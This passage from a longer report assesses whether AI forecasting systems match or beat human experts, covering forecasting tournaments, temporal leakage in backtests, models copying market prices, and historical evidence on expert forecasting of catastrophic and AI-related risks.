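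New human forecasts would resolve more of this dispute than further argument. The Institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, along with new dataset questions and questions answered with a range of values instead of a yes or no. Harford wrote in his column that the human forecasts were still being gathered. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July announcement as the evidence for ForecastBench parity. Good Judgment expects the new round to update the human score without fixing the problem, because the new score will immediately start to age. It would prefer a continuous contest with questions nominated by public and private decision-makers.

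### The Metaculus Cup

People and bots also compete individually in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament with several editions a year. The best bot has placed higher in each recent edition. Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025) reports that a bot built by Metaculus came 25th in the Cup that ended around June 2025, and that Mantic's system came eighth of 549 in the next one. Mantic's system then came fourth in the fall, and Preseen's came third in spring 2026.

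On August 20, near the end of the summer 2026 Cup, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, according to de Neufville. Two people were next with 621 and 588, followed by bots from Cassi and Mantic. Bots held five of the top ten places. These standings were not final. The fall Cup is still running, and Metaculus (2026) lists its end date as January 1, 2027.

A Cup has only about 50 or 60 questions, which leaves a great deal to luck. The spring FutureEval season gives an idea of how much. Over 99 questions, the leading Pros' average scores were each uncertain by about seven points either way. With 50 questions that margin would be nearly ten. Yet fewer than five points separated the first Pro from the ninth, so a contest of this length can't reliably put forecasters of similar skill in order. (The margin overstates the uncertainty a little, because good forecasters tend to do well and badly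 on the same questions.)

A high rank in a large field can also mislead, because most entrants are amateurs and many answer only a few questions. In spring 2026 one of Metaculus's template bots, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, came 33rd of 1,130, in the top 3%. But only 54 entrants had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and among them 33rd place is below the middle. Claims that a bot "beat 97% of humans" usually depend on counting people who barely took part.

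The rise from 25th place to the lead over about a year is better evidence than any single result, but the more bots enter a Cup, the higher the luckiest of them will place. De Neufville, despite his work with Preseen, calls such results closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head competitions. Like FutureEval, they indicate that the best bots now compete with the best people, but they can't show which side is ahead.

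### What the questions cover and leave out

FutureEval's questions cover 17 categories, from elections and sports to pandemics and nuclear risks. In spring, forecasters had to predict, among other things, whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March, what petrol would cost in the United States in April and where March would rank among the warmest on record. Of the 99 shared questions, 63 were yes-or-no, 27 asked for a number and nine were multiple choice. The bot team beat the Pros by 3.47 points on the numerical questions but lost to them by 2.51 on the yes-or-no questions. These samples are small, but the yes-or-no result is more relevant to the agency, because its question about bird flu is of that type.

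All the questions resolved by the end of May. A pandemic question with a three-month deadline mostly tests how well a forecaster can follow an outbreak that is already in the news. Few of ForecastBench's longer questions have resolved, so the contests provide little evidence about slow or extreme risks.

The tournaments also leave out conditional forecasts. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander interviewed expected gradual improvement but thought the systems still trailed top superforecasters on conditional questions. The Institute is preparing a better test.

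A good conditional forecast may still not show the agency what its decision would cause. Governments order vaccine when an outbreak looks serious, so a forecaster could correctly expect more deaths in the years when they order it, even if the vaccine saves lives. No tournament can score forecasts of the order's effect, because nobody observes what would have happened without it. The Institute is trying to get around this with Freeciv, a free strategy game similar to *Civilization*, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the outcomes. Alexander suggests that forecasters' skill may drop by a similar amount from ordinary to causal questions in the game and in the real world, but nobody has yet shown this.

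The tournaments include questions about AI itself, but forecasters with good overall scores may do worse on them. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. Alexander's example is their summer 2026 forecast that AI had only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a famous set of mathematical problems, that year. Events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, and some experts doubt that AI forecasts have a special problem, but repeated errors in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance. Such errors would matter to an agency preparing for AI accidents, which would rely on forecasts in this field.

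The tournaments also give every forecaster questions that are already written, so they don't test the ability to write good ones. In trial runs by Good Judgment, AI systems that had to write their own questions assumed data that didn't exist, set ambiguous criteria and missed the political context that would have made a question useful. An agency that hands the whole job to AI would be relying on it to write the questions too.

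For the agency, the most important group missing from these tournaments is domain experts. Bright Line Watch has begun comparing expert forecasts with those of the Metaculus community and three AI systems, on questions from July 2026. It has expert forecasts for only six of the events, so even a perfect score by the AI systems would be weak evidence that the agency should overrule its epidemiologists.

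## Leaked answers and copied human forecasts

A live test takes months, and the health agency has to order its vaccine this year. A company selling an AI forecaster can instead offer a backtest, which scores the system overnight on a thousand questions about past events. But information from after the forecast date can reach the model in several ways. Researchers call this temporal leakage, and it makes the system look more accurate than it would be on questions about the future. Live tests prevent leakage, but a model can still copy forecasts that people have already made.

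### How the future gets into a backtest

One source of leaks is the training data. Training text from 2025 almost certainly includes the result of the 2024 US election, so careful developers ask only about events after the model's training cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns that this date may be unreliable. Companies publish it to tell users when answers may be out of date, and it may not cover data they collected later, such as people's ratings of answers. The only firm limit is the date the company released the model. For example, GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, answered that there was no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the prompt gave the cutoff as November 2023, the model correctly answered that they had met on November 15. This may have been a guess, because newspapers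 had discussed a possible visit in October.

Web search is probably a bigger problem. A backtest has to exclude every page from after the forecast date, and developers usually rely on the search engine's own date filter to do this. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's filter on 393 resolved questions from Metaculus. For 71% of the questions, the filtered results included at least one page containing major information about what happened later, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. DuckDuckGo did worse, at 81% and 55%.

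Some of these pages had changed after publication. For a question about North Korean missile launches, Google returned a database first published in 2017 that included launches up to 2023, and an otherwise harmless 2016 article whose sidebar now mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. A page can also leak the answer by omission. For example, a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran up to 2025 that includes no war reveals that there was none by 2024.

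To measure the effect, El Lahib and colleagues took 93 questions for which the search had turned up the answer and gave an OpenAI model different sets of pages. With only leak-free pages, its Brier score was 0.242, hardly better than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time. With the badly leaking pages, it was 0.108. These were the worst-affected questions, so leaks would improve the score on a whole backtest by less.

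Today's search engines rank pages using present-day knowledge, so the order of the results can still leak information after every leaked page is deleted. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, and the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently. A model researching a question about disease risks in 2020 would get a hint from that ranking, even though every page predated the cutoff.

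The choice of questions can also give the answer away. Paleka and colleagues imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because otherwise the traveller couldn't know it yet. Similarly, a backtest run in 2025 could include the question of whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100 only because she had already died, as she would have turned 100 in 2026. In one dataset, at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early in this way. In another, at least 10% were trivial for anyone who knew that they had resolved by August 2024. This is a problem for questions about disasters, because a backtest run today can include "Will there be a flu pandemic before 2035?" only if the pandemic has already happened. Researchers can avoid the problem by using only questions for which either answer could be confirmed by now.

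Questions that researchers write from news reports after the event can also give away their answers. One such dataset asks whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. The wording of these questions contained so many clues that even simple classifiers got more than 80% of them right.

Developers can reduce leakage by adding their own filters. In an audit for *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for running backtests, 1.37% of 10,000 search results that had passed the filter still leaked. A system may read a hundred results for one question, so if leaks were spread at random, about three-quarters of the questions would have at least one. Leaks probably cluster, so the true share should be lower. Filtering can also make a forecaster look more accurate than it is. Paleka and colleagues point out that an article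 may have pointed to the wrong outcome before its publisher updated it. The filter then removes a page that would have misled someone forecasting at the time.

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) measured how much the leaks influenced the forecasts. It split each rationale into separate claims, estimated how far each claim moved the forecast, and checked when the claim had become public. On questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs, where only search could leak, later information accounted for 17% to 18.5% of the total influence even though searches were filtered by date. Checking every claim and redoing the flawed forecasts cut this to between 2.7% and 4.2%. On older questions, the same checks made Brier scores worse by 0.003 to 0.015. Some of the lost accuracy presumably came from leaks, though the checks may also have removed legitimate evidence.

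### What a partial leak is worth

A model doesn't have to remember the answer to benefit. It may only have read that hospitals were filling up. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, treat a leak as a pull toward the outcome:

leaked forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Here w is 0 if nothing leaked and 1 if the model knows the answer. The pull shrinks the gap between forecast and outcome by a factor of (1 − w). If the honest forecast would have had a Brier score of b0, the leaked one has (1 − w)² · b0, and the leak has improved the score by

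b0 − (1 − w)² · b0 = b0 · w(2 − w).

Suppose the model would have forecast 30% without a leak and the event happened, so b0 is 0.49. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to the truth raises it to 65%, which scores 0.1225. This improves the score by 0.3675, or 75% of the improvement from knowing the answer. Moving the forecast only 30% of the way gives 51% of the full improvement.

The gain also depends on b0, so leaks matter most when the outcome was a surprise. If the honest forecast was 95% and the event happened, even perfect recall of the outcome improves the score by only 0.0025. If the honest forecast of a pandemic was 2% and one occurred, a leak that moves the forecast halfway to the correct answer improves the score by 0.72. Famous disasters are therefore about the worst material for a backtest, because they surprised people and so much of the training data describes them. The agency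 should give almost no weight to a vendor's claim that its system would have predicted COVID-19.

Zhang and Stadie tested the formula by deliberately leaking outcomes to a model. They trained two copies of the same model on news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, and only one copy's documents included the outcomes. One document with the outcome per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula overstated the gain on the hardest questions, where the model learned less of what the documents contained, so the 0.72 is better treated as an upper limit.

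### Measuring the leakage in a score

The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. If the model has memorized answers, it should do better on the older questions. Zhang and Stadie made the same kind of comparison for five leading models, but used only questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs, so none of the answers could be in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions, by as much as 0.061.

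Comparing a model's scores before and after its cutoff can't show how much leaked answers helped, because the model also legitimately knows more about the period around the cutoff, and this knowledge then goes stale. Suppose its Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.10 on questions from before the cutoff and 0.15 on later ones. Leaked answers could explain the difference, but so could fresher knowledge. Nobody observes the score the model would have had on the older questions without leaks, which could be 0.10, 0.15 or much worse. Zhang and Stadie prove that the two scores alone are compatible with leaks having improved the older score by anything from zero to 0.90, however many questions the test includes. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out leaks either, because leaks may be hiding a weakness on the older questions.

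To separate leakage from recent knowledge, an auditor needs an outside reference, such as an accurately known training cutoff. A model's legitimate knowledge gradually becomes less useful for later questions, but the model can't have memorized outcomes from after the cutoff, so a sudden jump in error at the cutoff is a sign of leakage. The jump measures leakage only for questions near that date.

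The other usable reference is a control model that can't have memorized the answers but whose knowledge goes out of date in the same way. If the model under test gets worse by 0.05 after the cutoff and the control gets worse by 0.04, leakage accounts for the remaining 0.01, which the auditor adds to the model's backtest score. A badly chosen control can make leakage appear where there is none. With GPT-5 as the control, none of the five models tested this way showed significant leakage, but with the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the leakage estimate for one of them rose to 0.055.

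The jump test found one sign of possible leakage, a 0.078 rise in GPT-5.5's error at its December 2025 cutoff relative to archived live forecasts from two related models. Relative to models from other companies, the rise was only 0.034, which could be chance. The negative results are weak reassurance because the tests with a control could have missed leakage smaller than roughly 0.05 to 0.10. The best forecasters usually differ by much less than that.

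Leakage can also distort comparisons between models. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models about 254 yes-or-no questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Ten models were commercial, five were small enough to run locally, and none could search the web. On the original 208 questions, the small models' average forecast had a Brier score 35.8% worse than the commercial models' average forecast. On 94 questions that resolved after every model's training cutoff, the gap was 8.9%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth, while the small LLaMA 3.1 8B rose from 14th to sixth.

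Douven attributes the change to leaked answers, and checked that it was not simply due to different questions. On the 48 clean questions from the original set, the gap was still only 13.4%. But most of the commercial models also had later cutoffs, so some of their lost advantage may have come from legitimate knowledge of recent events, a confusion Zhang and Stadie describe. On the clean questions, the commercial models' average scored 0.312 and the small models' 0.340, both worse than answering 50% every time. Two groups that can't do the task without search will tend to look alike. The cutoffs are also uncertain, since Douven lists September 2024 for GPT-5.4 and Zhang and Stadie list August 2025. Douven's result is a good reason to distrust model rankings from backtests, but it probably overstates how much of the commercial models' skill was memory.

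### A backtest that matched the superforecasters

Alur and colleagues reported that the AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.108 on 498 ForecastBench questions, against 0.111 for the superforecasters' median. This was a backtest, but they took more care over leakage than most. The base model, o3, had a stated knowledge cutoff of May 2024, before the superforecasters answered the questions. A second model checked the search results for leaks, and the researchers estimated that 1.65% of the results contained them. Removing every response the second model flagged worsened the score of a simpler version of the system from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Answering 50% on each question with five or more flags raised it only to 0.1166.

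These checks make a large effect from search unlikely, but they can't exclude a small one. The researchers inspected 502 search records themselves and found that the checking model had caught 16 leaks and missed nine. OpenAI also released o3 in April 2025, after many of the questions had resolved, so its training data may have contained some of the answers.

The system's lead over the superforecasters was 0.0034 per question, or about 1.7 in total over 498 questions. By Zhang and Stadie's formula, leaks on five questions would be enough to produce that lead if each leak raised the probability given to the actual outcome from 30% to 65%. (Stadie co-wrote both papers.) The lead was also not statistically significant. The backtest is decent evidence that the system was about as accurate as the superforecasters on these questions, but no evidence that it was more accurate.

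The system also slightly beat the market price in its live test, scoring 0.100 to the market's 0.111, but 64 markets are too few to show which was more accurate. The near-parity in the 2026 tournaments makes the backtest easier to believe, but an agency reading it in 2025 would have had to wait for those results.

### What live tests leave open

A live test prevents all these leaks, but it can still reward gambling. Paleka and colleagues give the example of forecasters who answer questions about American politics in 2025 before the 2024 election. A forecaster who answers every question as if one party were certain to win has roughly an even chance of an excellent score, while a careful forecaster who allows for both results will rarely come top. When many systems compete, the winner may be one that happened to assume the right result, so an agency should look for good results over several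 separate periods.

Live tests also don't show where a forecast came from. On market questions, ForecastBench gives both models and superforecasters the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. Good Judgment quotes the benchmark's team as saying that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown and matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what score a forecaster would get by copying alone. Dominus is a pseudonym, but the post describes the method in detail and uses public data. These are the results for market questions as of August 2026, on ForecastBench's index (guessing earns 50):

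| Forecast | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price (median) | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price (median) | 68.1 |
| Copying the price supplied | 70.9 |
| The price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

ForecastBench's own models would have done better if they had submitted the market price unchanged. Dominus then tested 527 sets of forecasts, from AI systems and people, against the market. Of these, 442 were significantly worse, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

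Dominus describes the 442 as worse than the price they were given, but that count is too harsh because the test used the price on the due date, which was ten days more recent. Over 3,175 questions, the later price had a Brier score of 0.077 and the supplied price 0.084, so an entry that copied the supplied price exactly could fail the test. Of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard, 239 did no better than the later price and 204 did no better than the supplied one. Most entries therefore still show no visible improvement on the market price.

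Without the correction for multiple tests, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median beat the fresher price, by 0.022 and 0.017. Dominus argues that leaving out the correction is fair because other people had already singled out these two. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were in the benchmark from the start as the human comparison. It is less reasonable for Cassi's system, which the Forecasting Research Institute singled out in July because it had scored well, largely on the same questions. Its lead over the market is promising but needs to be confirmed on new questions.

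Dominus raised the choice of price with the Forecasting Research Institute. The Institute replied that the due-date price is the right comparison because leaderboard entrants have tools and can look up the current price. That is a good reason to use the due-date price for ranking systems, but it still isn't the price the systems were given. Dominus also acknowledges that the Institute had already disclosed the advantage of seeing prices, and says the objection is to how other people use the scores.

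### Testing whether a forecast adds anything

The agency can test directly whether the AI forecasts add information to the market's prices. Suppose the market priced 1,000 events at 5%, and 50 of them happened. The AI forecaster gave half of the events 2% and the other half 8%. If 10 events happened in the first half and 40 in the second, the AI forecasts contained information that the market's prices didn't. If 25 happened in each half, the differences between the AI forecasts and the market's prices were noise.

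Real prices vary, so researchers use a regression, which estimates how the outcomes depend on both forecasts at once:

log odds of the event = a + b × (log odds of the price) + c × (log odds of the AI forecast)

If c is zero, the AI forecast adds nothing once the price is known. But when the AI forecast and the price are nearly identical, the regression can't separate their contributions, and the estimate of c becomes very noisy. Comparing the logarithmic scores of the regression fitted with and without the AI forecast is more reliable.

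*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) did this for 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It is a preprint from Vaticinus Research, which also develops forecasting systems. Adding a general-purpose model's forecast to the price improved the logarithmic score by about 0.001 on average, equivalent to giving the actual outcome a probability about 0.1% higher in relative terms. Newer models added no more than older ones. Adding superforecasters' forecasts improved the score by 0.09, or about 9%.

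The human figure comes from a single round with 56 market questions. On those questions, the superforecasters' advantage over the models was 0.087, with a confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.177, so the true advantage could be much smaller. The models mostly used simple prompts. Systems from outside teams, which do more research, added 0.004 on average, but nearly all of that gain disappears when their best round is excluded. Vaticinus Research therefore has strong evidence that a plain language model adds little to a liquid market, but much weaker evidence about specialized systems such as Cassi's.

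A forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still improve the market's forecast when the two are combined. On a harder backtest of 322 market questions, each asked at five dates, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111 (lower is better). The best mixture, with two-thirds of the weight on the market and one-third on the AI forecast, scored 0.106. An agency would hope for this result from an adviser, but it has to see it in a live test. An answer that leaks into a backtest was not in the old market price, so it would appear in the regression as information added by the AI.

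Alur and colleagues also found that, on 76 ForecastBench market questions, the best mixture gave 87% of the weight to the AI forecast and hardly any to the market price. This result is easy to misread because the system had been given the price, so its forecast already included what the price could contribute.

### If the copied crowd is disbanded

Copying does no harm if the agency only wants the best available number, since a market price is good evidence. Copying becomes a problem when the agency treats the AI forecaster's record as a reason to get rid of the crowd. Suppose the agency pays for the volunteer forecasters who put the risk of bird flu at 5%. The AI forecaster has matched their accuracy for two years at a small fraction of the cost, so the agency cancels the panel. If the AI forecaster had been reading the panel's published forecasts, its accuracy will now fall, and the agency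 will have no panel to compare it with.

Some systems lose much more accuracy than others without the market price. ForecastBench's own models dropped almost to the level of guessing. The AIA Forecaster, which does its own research, scored 0.075 on the 76 market questions with the price and 0.085 without it (lower is better), while the price alone scored 0.096. If those backtest figures are right, the AIA Forecaster would have kept most of its accuracy after the market closed.

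Leaving the market price out of the prompt is not enough to test whether an AI forecaster can do without it, because the forecaster can look it up. Alur and colleagues blocked the main prediction-market sites, but news articles quote market odds too. Good Judgment points out that the AI system in the *Financial Times* test on interest rates "relied heavily on market-based trackers", according to its rationale for the April 2026 decision. An AI forecast about bird flu may similarly depend on epidemiologists' published assessments, which would also stop if the agency let its epidemiologists go.

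Before the agency cancels the panel, it should have the panel and the AI forecaster answer the same new questions, and keep the panel's answers private until both have finished. Metaculus did this with its professional forecasters, and the bots nearly matched them in 2026. Because the professionals' answers were private, that result is better evidence of independent skill than a high score on ForecastBench's market questions, although the bots may still have found prices for similar questions elsewhere. Many questions about pandemics and wars have no market, so the relevant score for those is the one an AI forecaster gets without being given a market price.

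## How well human experts forecast catastrophic risks

An AI forecaster only has to be better than the health agency's epidemiologists to replace them, so the agency needs to know how well experts usually forecast. Researchers have compared expert predictions with the alternatives for about a century. Experts have a poor record of turning what they know into accurate predictions, but nearly all of the evidence comes from events far more common than pandemics.

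### Formulas against clinicians

In 1928 the sociologist Burgess compared two ways of predicting which of 3,000 Illinois prisoners would succeed on parole. He counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and previous offences, were in each prisoner's favour, and he asked three prison psychiatrists for their predictions. The psychiatrists were slightly better at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided. Grove and Meehl believe this was the first such comparison (*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, 1996).

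In 1954, Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing statistical prediction with experts' informal judgment, and the statistical method did at least as well in all of them. Grove and Meehl later reviewed 136 studies of health and human behaviour. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the two methods were about equal in 64, and the clinicians were clearly more accurate in eight. A clear difference meant one about as large as that between getting 50% and 60% of cases right. In most studies the clinicians had all of the formula's information and more, and their training and experience made little difference. Grove, Zald and colleagues put the formulas' average advantage at about 10% in the full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*.

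This result is solid, but only part of it carries over to pandemics. A formula needs many past cases, and Burgess had 3,000 parolees, while the agency has only four flu pandemics. An AI forecaster also differs from Burgess's tally. Grove and Meehl counted a method as mechanical only if it always gave the same prediction from the same data. A language model combines the evidence informally and may give a different answer the next time, so in that respect it resembles the psychiatrists.

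The formulas also depended on experts. Burgess used expert opinion to decide which factors counted in a prisoner's favour. In a 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia, the formula combined 30 ratings of each patient, some of them the sort of interpretation psychiatrists make every day. It correctly identified 90% of the patients who went into remission, while the psychiatric staff identified 52%. The clinicians evidently noticed useful things about their patients but combined them badly.

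### Tetlock's political experts

Political forecasting is closer to the agency's problem, because each crisis differs from the last. Between 1984 and 2003, Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 experts, including officials, professors and journalists, according to PanAm Post's *Why Experts Almost Always Get It Wrong* (2019). Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that on a typical question, the expert divided ten points among three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election.

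The average expert did slightly better than chance and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same, according to an essay in Cato Unbound. Chance here means giving each of three possible outcomes a probability of one third. *How to See the Future and Know It When You See It*, by Tetlock and Gardner, compares this to a chimpanzee throwing darts.

Collins points out in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the other people Tetlock tested did worse than the experts, although people often cite the study as proof that experts can't forecast. The experts' average also combines two groups, one that did worse than random guessing and one that did better. An agency therefore learns little from the average and needs its own experts' records. It should also compare any AI forecaster with the more-of-the-same rule, which takes almost no effort to run.

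### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Neither line of research covered global catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute took these on in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were roughly half superforecasters and half experts on subjects such as AI, biological risks and nuclear weapons. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median forecasts:

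| Event by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

The two groups differed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Knowledge of AI is little help in judging the risk from viruses, so part of the disagreement probably comes from different general views of how fragile the world is.

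The organizers tried to narrow the gap. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them, first with others of the same type and then in mixed groups. They could earn money for persuading others and for predicting others' forecasts. After four months, neither side had changed the other's views much.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when nobody will check their answers for decades. In support, they found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* similarly describes much more agreement about near-term AI developments than about AI risk.

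Some participants blamed the format for the lack of agreement. One recalled waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time the details of the argument had faded from memory. The format may explain part of the disagreement. Live conversation might work better, but the agency shouldn't count on its epidemiologists and forecasters settling on one number.

The wording of the question can matter even more than the choice of forecaster. When the Institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds ("1 in …") instead of percentages, their estimates were about a million times lower. An Institute employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, but the tournament didn't test it. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the tournament's figures as its gold standard for biological catastrophes because they are probably the best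 available. That may well be true, but they could still be wrong by a factor of ten.

### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, all of them short-term. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them near the third percentile of participants.

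The overall tie concealed a large difference on AI. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
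| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more than the experts. On Metaculus's head-to-head scale, the experts' lead on these questions would average about 104 points. For comparison, the gap between the professionals and the bots in spring 2026 was 1.25 points. However, all four results reflect the same unexpectedly fast AI progress, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

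The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster technical change than the superforecasters did in both climate technology and AI, so their better AI forecasts may partly reflect general optimism about technology as well as insight.

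Individual participants in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was probably enough to beat the no-change rule, but there was no sign that it beat the trend rule. Outperforming a typical expert on such questions is therefore a low standard, and an AI forecaster should also have to outperform a panel's median and the trend rule.

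The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, so their success doesn't make them useful for deciding when to order vaccines.

The Institute also checked whether the more accurate participants shared a view of the long-term risks. If they had mostly sided with the superforecasters, the agency would have had a reason to prefer 9% to 20%. The correlations between accuracy and long-term forecasts were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This is a weak test because 38 questions measure skill only roughly, which tends to hide real correlations. Still, short-term accuracy in the tournament so far gives no reason to prefer either estimate. The next group of questions resolves in 2030.

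### Biological risks from AI

The tournament's questions ranged from hydrogen to extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a narrower study. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%.

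The researchers then asked how the estimate would change if AI gained certain abilities, such as matching the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. If that happened, the median expert put the risk at 1.5%, five times the original estimate, and the generalists' answers were similar. Most participants expected AI to reach this level after 2030. When the Institute and SecureBio ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, at least five years earlier than most participants had expected.

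Taken literally, the answers imply that the fivefold increase has already happened. Yet in a later survey of 77 superforecasters and experts, the median chance of a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, even though this survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The surveys had different participants, so the forecasters may not have contradicted themselves. But an agency shouldn't use the conditional figure of 1.5% in its budget simply because AI has passed the test. The middle half of the later forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold difference.

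The later survey, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, also tested its participants against a real result. The nonprofit Active Site had given 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, and had randomly chosen which of them could use AI models as well as the internet. Before the results were known, the participants forecast how many novices would complete all three core tasks:

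| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast (17 people) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast (30 people) | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest and the virologists did worst, with biosecurity experts in between. With groups this small, none of the differences was statistically significant.

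The virologists' main error was in judging how well novices would do, not how much AI would help. People who handle cells every day may forget how hard the work is for a beginner. The virologists expected AI to raise the success rate by about a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double. The ranking doesn't show that virologists understand AI's effect on laboratory work less well than generalists do.

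After learning the results, 65 of the participants forecast the outbreak risk again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the forecasts moved noticeably closer together. Forecasts had converged less over four months of argument in the 2022 tournament. The participants had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so the change can't all be attributed to the experiment, but it suggests that the agency could do more to settle a dispute by paying for a measurement than by holding another meeting.

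### Two surveys, two levels of alarm

Forecasts of AI catastrophe depend heavily on how catastrophe is defined. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts under several definitions from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70% and the public 35%.

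Superforecasters, then, don't simply dismiss the dangers of AI. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the experts' median forecasts were much lower and depended on how fast AI advances:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Some forecasters argued in writing that smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protections before anything on this scale could happen. The disagreement is partly about politics, which AI experts may understand no better than anyone else.

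Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) reported far higher figures in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasons between rounds. Their 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic results by late 2030 if nobody took further precautions. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

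Much of the gap comes from how catastrophe is defined. Saeri and colleagues defined it as a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or harm on a similar scale to something intangible such as democracy. They also reported averages, which a few very high answers can raise, while the Institute reported medians.

Even so, the two panels' forecasts are hard to reconcile. The Institute's experts put a quarter of their 62% probability for the smaller event, or about 16%, before 2031. The Delphi panel gave 21.5% to just one of its 24 risks, even though its threshold for deaths was much higher. Either the Delphi experts were thinking mainly of intangible harms, which the Institute's question left out, or the two groups disagree.

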